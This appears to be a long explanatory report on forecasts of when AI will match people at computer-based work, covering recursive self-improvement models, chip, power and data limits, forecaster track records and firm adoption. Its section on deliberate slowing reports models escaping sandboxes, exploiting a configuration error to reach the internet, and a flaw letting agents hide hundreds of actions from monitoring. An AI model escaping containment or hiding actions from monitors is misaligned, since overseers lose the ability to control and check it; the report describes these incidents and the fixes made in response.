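The supply of agent labour is growing fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents rose 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while their raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. A Russian report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that a GB300 chip can in theory do eight times as much agent work as an older H200, but that the next generation will bring only a further 2.2-fold gain. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half its calculated throughput.

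Prices could stay high despite this growth if chips remain scarce. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs $1 to provide and replaces an hour of work worth $50. If there are too few chips to meet demand, firms will bid against each other, and the price could rise towards $50. More efficient software would let the same chips run more agents, but the shortage could continue because firms would use better agents for more tasks.

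If computing power runs short, Epoch AI expects frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. It also expects those smaller models to match today's frontier models quickly. Firms could then pay less each year for routine work but still pay heavily for AI that rivals their best people, as long as limits on investment and electricity keep chips scarce.

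## What could speed progress up or hold it back?

The dates in the earlier sections assume that current trends continue, but progress could speed up or slow down. The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems have begun to do AI research. If better systems find better training methods, and those methods produce still better systems, AI could match the best people at computer-based tasks sooner than those dates. Shortages of chips, electricity, money or training data could delay it. It could also take longer if bigger models still lack some necessary ability, or if developers decide to slow down.

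### When does the feedback sustain itself?

This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement. According to a research note from METR (2026), some people use the term for any process in which models help build better models, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or for research that runs without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more precisely whether progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

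The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automating research doesn't guarantee such an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need only half the compute to train a model of a given ability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which research adds to A. Existing algorithms affect Ȧ in two ways. Past discoveries make further ones easier or, more often, harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

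d + r × c > 1

where d is the percentage change in Ȧ that a 1% rise in A causes directly, c is the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1% rise in A, and r is the percentage gain in Ȧ from a 1% rise in capability.

Suppose d is 0.4 and AI gives no help. Each time A doubles, Ȧ rises by only 32%, so the percentage growth rate, Ȧ/A, falls by about a third. If AI's help adds 0.7, for a total of 1.1, each doubling of A more than doubles Ȧ, and the growth rate rises by about 7%.

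Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition using a ratio that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and building the next model, and σ measures how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. But the length of the cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. With an R of 1.5 and six months between models, a gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how many researchers or agents work on it.

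More chips and staff also produce fast progress, so fast progress is weak evidence that the feedback sustains itself. A self-sustaining process can also start slowly enough to look like an ordinary trend. Studying one company is not enough, because laboratories can benefit from each other's improvements. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain a further 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain it.

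### What the companies measure

Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff wrote everything themselves before 2023, then copied short snippets from a chatbot, and later used agents that edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

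Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, research overall would be only about 1.8 times faster.

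Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's role in its research more broadly. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based these figures on internal records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat system.

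The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, because cheap agents may lead many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Evidence about the quality of Claude's research decisions is more relevant to the next model's timing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers at such decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

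OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably finds the agents' work valuable if it gives them so much more compute. But according to Naam's reading of OpenAI's own records, described earlier, its agents improved much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, is another reason for caution. According to The Decoder, contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It gave each of six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. Only two of the models made meaningful progress.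 METR considers its estimate of the labour cost very uncertain, and the contest covers a narrow kind of research. But this kind should suit AI best, because progress can be measured by timing the training.

Companies can also base judgements about their own models on limited evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests were no longer informative because Opus 4.6 had done so well on them.

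### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition by combining three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. They set it at 1 because both have grown about threefold a year. The second is how much the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with effective compute. They estimate a rise of about 6.5 points for a 2.7-fold increase, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The third is how much each ECI point adds to research effort, which has to be about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

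Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high.

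The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. The table shows how the threshold would change across these estimates if research inputs still tripled each year.

| Algorithmic progress, per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3× | 15% |
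| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

With tenfold progress, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI had raised their productivity 1.4- to 2-fold. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of that range, the gain is about 4% per point, which is too small in every row. Research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year because companies run many more agents. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

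In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reached a similar view before Epoch AI had published a score for Mythos Preview. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and METR's note doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

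The computing power needed for experiments might hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A thousand automated researchers with no spare chips would have to wait to test their ideas. They might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, but attempts to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

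Acceleration could also be brief. AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easiest to optimise, then have little left to gain from them. For instance, if a program already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that. Progress would then slow unless AI also improved the other parts.

Progress could also speed up in narrow skills such as coding, mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can check the results, but not in the broad skills that most employers pay for. The narrow skills are enough to keep AI research going. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would fit GPT-6 Astra's results, since the model came close to completing the hardest set of FrontierMath problems but finished only a fifth of the freelance projects. The narrow skills might still help with the broad ones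 eventually, for example if automated researchers discovered how models could learn from far fewer examples.

### Chips, power and money

Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips forever. In its September 2025 projections, Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it ran, and expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a single run would need a quarter of all capacity by about September 2028, and few companies could obtain that much while also serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that the world's stock of chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, which would move that point to early 2031. Chip supply is therefore a serious problem for forecasts that run into the 2030s but a smaller one for forecasts about 2027 or 2028.

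Electricity is a more local problem. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city, and developers to spread the work across several data centres so that no single site has to supply all the power. Developers would need communities willing to host those sites. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

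Money sets a firmer limit in the long run. Epoch AI projects that the computing clusters for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. If spending then kept growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would reach 10% of GDP about two and a half years later. Growth in spending would have to slow well before then unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy. It could also slow much sooner, because laboratories rely heavily on outside investors, who may lose confidence.

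If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 a year and better algorithms by 3, for a combined 4.5. A 100,000-fold increase would then take 7.7 years, compared with 4.8 at their unrounded rate with spending growth included. The delay would be longer if, as some evidence suggests, researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms.

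According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall caused by chips or energy unlikely because growth has not visibly flattened so far. This is weak evidence, since Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to eventually turn rapid growth into an S-shaped curve, which looks much like exponential growth in its early part. Projections of chip supply are a better reason to think such limits won't stall progress in the next two years.

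### Training data for work that is hard to check

Epoch AI reports that the text datasets used to train AI models grew 2.7-fold a year until recently. High-quality human writing is becoming scarce, but developers can also use images and video, or have models attempt problems and then train them on the successful attempts. This last method uses compute to produce training data, which is why Epoch AI doesn't expect a shortage of data to halt progress before 2030.

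Training on successful attempts works best where a program can check the results, but a program can't easily check whether a legal strategy was wise or a client will like a kitchen design. Developers can pay experts to write tasks and marking schemes, as Mercor does for accounting, but each good example takes hours of a professional's time.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. Some of that improvement, such as filtering bad text out of a training set, can happen only once. But they also suggest that AI could help design new practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. A model that can recognise good work could also grade other models' attempts, although its grades may be too generous, as when the AI judge passed three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as it should have.

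So far, scarce data has made progress uneven but has not prevented it. Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have both risen steeply, even though little of the work in either has a single right answer. But GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor at mathematics and worse on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. This would make sense if training most reliably improved skills whose results can be checked.

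### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful over months by learning, for example, which client always pays late or which colleague to ask about an odd invoice. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Its apparent memory of an employer comes from text that the surrounding program supplies, such as earlier messages, notes or company files. If a lesson isn't in that text, the model has to work it out again.

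Firms can partly compensate by keeping good notes, and an agent can read in minutes files that would take a new employee weeks. But in 2025 Epoch AI listed among AI's main weaknesses that it struggled to apply long material to hard problems, even though it could skim the material much faster than a person. Models have improved since then, but the accounting agent that never opened the crucial document would have needed to know where to look, which experienced employees often learn from past mistakes.

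It is hard to say whether this weakness will delay a drop-in remote worker, because the main tests barely measure it. The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and METR's tasks all use isolated jobs that a capable outsider could do. A better test would keep an agent in the same role for six months and compare its last month with its first. Possible future breakthroughs, according to Cunningham and colleagues, include efficient learning in new surroundings and algorithms that let a model update its parameters while in use. Such a breakthrough could bring sudden change, since a firm could copy everything one agent had learned to thousands of others.

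### Reliability, and the case against language models

Unreliability is the sceptics' best-supported objection. In the accounting test, agents almost never got a task right every time, and the rough calculation from OpenAI's records showed little growth in the time horizon at 80% reliability. The main counter-argument is METR's finding that horizons at 50% and 80% grow at similar rates. But METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, where agents face vague instructions and awkward software, so the finding may not apply there.

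Some critics think language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that they can't, because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan within it. Results on the Remote Labor Index lend this some support, because even the best system tested there struggles with 3D models.

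AI could match people at computer-based work without human-level intelligence in every respect. It wouldn't have to rely on text prediction alone, because today's agents also learn from trial and error and use tools. LeCun could be right about pure language models, and systems built around them could still do most office work. His objection is a bigger problem for forecasts that depend on AI understanding physical objects. Epoch AI, which is much more optimistic about scaling, also says it is unclear whether general intelligence will require significant new algorithms.

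Some narrower sceptical claims have already failed. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and programmer, called AI agents "slop". Two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were transforming his profession, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Predictions in 2024 that scaling was about to "hit a wall" have also fared badly, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster from that year on. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI (2026) reports that models now reach top scores within months on tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years.

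Epoch AI's September 2025 list of AI's weaknesses included taking consequential actions without close guidance. In 2026, however, Genewein and colleagues cited AI runs that had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The doubts about reliability and about applying what a system has read have held up better. The failed predictions were mostly about what AI could do at its best on a well-defined problem, while the surviving ones are about whether it can do ordinary work every day without someone checking it.

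### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep software away from other systems. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

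OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If time horizons double every four months, 11 days is about a tenth of the time one doubling takes. By November, Epoch AI was testing another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's work.

The new restrictions may have a more lasting effect than the lost days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and barred internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. METR and Redwood Research separately described several vulnerabilities from a review earlier in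 the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. More such incidents would give companies a reason to restrict their agents further, which would weaken the research feedback because less of AI's potential help would go into building the next model.

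AI companies could devote more compute to safety without slowing progress much. Raj reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work during a sample week in July. Doubling that share would cut the compute left for other research by about 6%. A company whose supply of chips grew 3.3-fold a year would make up the difference in about three weeks.

A long slowdown would require rivals to act together. In June 2026, To Vima reported, Anthropic said that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing" and called for a way to verify that every developer was complying. According to a later public statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world still lacks the technical and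 governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Neither document commits a company to when a pause would start or how long it would last.

Even an effective pause in training would leave existing models in use. Firms could keep connecting these models to company records and redesigning jobs around them, and Genewein and colleagues expect today's models to keep getting cheaper to run even if frontier models stop improving. A pause would therefore delay AI matching top practitioners more than it would delay the automation of routine office work.

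## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Published forecasts of when AI will match people at computer-based work range from 2027 to around 2050, and forecasts for some related events fall near the end of the century. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What each date refers to

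Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, which puts his deadline between February and August 2027. He said AI was close to "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks", Futurism reported. Elon Musk's deadline for digital work is the end of 2027, and the Free Press Journal reported that the fields he named include accounting, legal work and scientific modelling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower prediction at Davos in January 2026. He said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

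In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Their group, the AI Futures Project, now defines its milestones by whether an AI company would choose AI over people. An automated coder exists once the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard very close to best-case human performance. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating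 AI would arrive before 2028.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, uses a lower standard in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters'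 is 2047.

AI Impacts, a research project, polls people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

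| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI beats people at anything purely digital | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
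| Alexander | June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance by 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2042 |

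### Most tasks or every occupation?

A system could fit Suleyman's description and fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's. If it matched an ordinary professional on 60% of office tasks and failed at the rest, it would fit Suleyman's description because it would have human-level performance on most tasks. But it would not meet the institute's definition if the best tenth of professionals still did better in even one occupation, such as architecture. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88% on GDPval and arguably already meets a loose version of Suleyman's standard, although it completed only 21% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

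AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, so its date depends partly on robots. It also requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the institute would accept AI that cost five times as much as a person.

Wording alone can move forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close, but the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even larger gap in the 2023 round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends pooling the answers to the two questions and giving a range. For 2023,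 that meant a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Under a looser definition, many researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small, but it seems very unlikely that a fifth of any expert group would say the same about the institute's definition.

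The numbers also depend on the conditions attached to them. The institute's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by 2050, and about 20% by 2039, the experts' 25% date. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Someone who took the middle of its range, 50%, but saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the event would have an unconditional forecast of 35%. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown in the same post. If it happened, the event's failure to occur in 2027 would not count against their forecast.

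### Fast progress with nearly steady employment

Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, publishes much more moderate forecasts for jobs. On 18 October 2026, the median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were for total US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Official projections that largely leave AI out show employment growing by about 3% over the decade, so Metaculus forecasters expect employment in 2035 to be around 7% lower than those projections. The forecasters also expect median wages to rise, the working week to shorten by nearly two hours, and unemployment among new graduates to more than double by 2035.

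These numbers can be consistent with a belief in rapid progress, because the Metaculus forecasts are about how many people will have jobs, while the capability forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap" between the two, which he defines as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. If we interpolate between his figures and assume that the gap's length doesn't depend on when it starts, there is about a one-in-six chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2035.

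Metaculus forecasters give similar reasons. One expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace established ones. This forecaster points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even after digital cameras had made film processing nearly obsolete. The same forecaster expects many jobs to have a long tail of tasks that AI will be slow to master. Another comment mentions work that fails unless a person does one part of it.

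Total employment also understates disruption, because people who lose a job and find another still count as employed. About 37% of US jobs can be done from home. If AI displaced 36% of the people in those jobs and half of those displaced found other work, more than one US worker in eight would have lost a job, but employment would be only 6.7% lower than otherwise. That would still be enough to turn 3% growth into a 4% fall.

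A median of −4% is also compatible with a substantial risk of a much worse outcome. One professional forecaster on the site expects mass unemployment by 2035 when averaging over all the scenarios they consider possible.

The employment forecast is harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's dates. If AI matched top experts in 2027 and kept improving, it would have eight years to affect employment by 2035, and it could help firms adopt it. Anyone who expected this and still predicted a fall of only 4% would have to count on strict regulation, a slowdown or a lot of new work for people. The Metaculus figures predate the group's November update, so forecasters may still revise them.

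### How *AI 2027* has scored

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly compared its scenario with what happened. In February 2026, Observer reported that the project put progress at about two thirds of the predicted pace. By August, the project estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, events that the scenario places 12 months apart would occur 16 months apart.

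An average of this kind hides errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened. It also predicted that the leading American laboratory would be secure against criminal hacking gangs, which the group doubts is true of Anthropic or OpenAI. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's figure for September 2026 was $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

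The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, their revised model put the automated coder at about May 2031, partly because it allowed for shortages of power and chips, as the Japanese technology editor 一色 explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons.

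The jump in November came mostly from one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

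That is a large change to base on an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 times, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold. The group's simpler extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of them rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The group posted quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that much of the evidence had been public for months, which suggests forecasters were too slow to respond to it.

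### Experts who expected too little

Most forecasters outside the AI companies have underestimated recent progress. Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, compared his own forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with the results. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, his forecast for the end of 2026 was also above average at 23%, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that by July.

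Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. The median forecast in AI Impacts' latest survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The institute's spring survey shows how forecasters can lag behind a visible trend. On 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability on METR's test took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's old rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's figure at 3 hours 6 minutes. Even at the old rate, AI would go from there to eight-hour tasks in less than ten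 months, but the experts' median date for an eight-hour task was 2030.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly by expecting the faster trend since 2024 to fade. He also misjudged how scores grow. If the trend is exponential at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

But most of the experts, like Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or total employment by now. The forecasts we can score today are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done especially well, so their errors don't imply that a 2050 median for every occupation is wrong by the same proportion.

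### Deadlines set by executives

Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By the end of 2025, no system had met any of the definitions in the table. It is now December 2026, and his second prediction looks likely to fail too.

The period Amodei forecast for software engineering ends in January 2027. AI writes most of the code at his company, Anthropic, but as of August it led only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer. Anthropic later put the figure at 80%.

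Other warnings are too vague to score, because a claim that something could happen isn't wrong if it doesn't happen. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and has since moderated that view, according to Mint.

Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, a kinder judgment than this record might suggest. He says someone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Tripling the current deadlines in the same way could extend both Suleyman's and Musk's windows to August 2030. But Todd's rule of thumb comes from a period of rapid technical progress, and it may be too generous for claims about entire professions.

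### How much weight does each source deserve?

Executives know about unreleased models and internal results, so their technical predictions are worth hearing. But they also need customers and investors to believe that AI will soon replace expensive labour. Their dates are best treated as the earliest plausible ones, particularly when an executive, like Suleyman, doesn't specify how good the AI's work must be.

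The AI Futures Project defines its events well, publishes its reasoning and admits its errors, and *AI 2027* has been closer to the truth than most forecasts. But the project grades its own work, it campaigns for a slowdown that short timelines help to justify, and its central dates have moved by years within a single year. Its November forecast is good evidence that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, and much weaker evidence that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The first would lead to the second only if automated research also improved AI at skills whose results are hard to check.

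The Forecasting Research Institute has no AI model to sell, and its question about AGI is the most precise in the table. Its panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks, which suggests that its capability dates should be earlier, though nobody can yet calculate by how much. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that in a different question, even the slowest scenario offered for 2030 described something close to AGI. If that framing influenced the panel, it should have encouraged faster forecasts, so it can't explain the underestimates.

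AI Impacts' survey has 1,580 usable responses, but only 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies. The answers also predate two years of fast progress. The change between rounds is more informative than any one date. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, a shift of 19 years over eight years of surveys.

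Metaculus has a good record on closed questions, but most of those ran for a much shorter time than its employment questions. Its employment forecasts still deserve more weight on jobs than any of the capability forecasts, because the people making them had to estimate how quickly firms would change.

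## How fast are firms handing work over, and what has happened to jobs?

Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress but nearly steady employment assume that firms will be slow to hand work over. Firms do face many obstacles. Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to close its books each month. The agent needs logins for the ledger, the payroll system and the bank, and giving it those logins creates new security risks. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) notes that companies often scatter their data across dozens of programs in incompatible or incomplete forms. The firm must also settle who is liable if the agent files a wrong tax return. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules restrict which tasks an AI system may do.

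Checking the agent's work is another obstacle. Even if the agent is right 99% of the time, staff may have to check everything, because they can't tell in advance which 1% is wrong. This costs money, and the firm also has to redesign the jobs of staff who now check accounts instead of preparing them. Someone senior also has to trust the accounts enough to sign them.

### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large economic effects will take decades to arrive. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy a great deal but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. Tawil gives the example of factories, which took more than forty years to redesign their floors to make the most of electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also measured reliability separately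 from capability, and found that nearly two years of rapid progress in what AI can do brought only modest gains in how consistently it does it.

The main reply is that an AI system able to serve as a drop-in remote worker would require much less redesign. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, but this system would join an office as a new employee does. It would use an ordinary login, search the same untidy folders and ask colleagues for missing information. Firms also already know how to hire and dismiss contractors. Integration would therefore take much less work, though questions of liability and licensing laws would remain.

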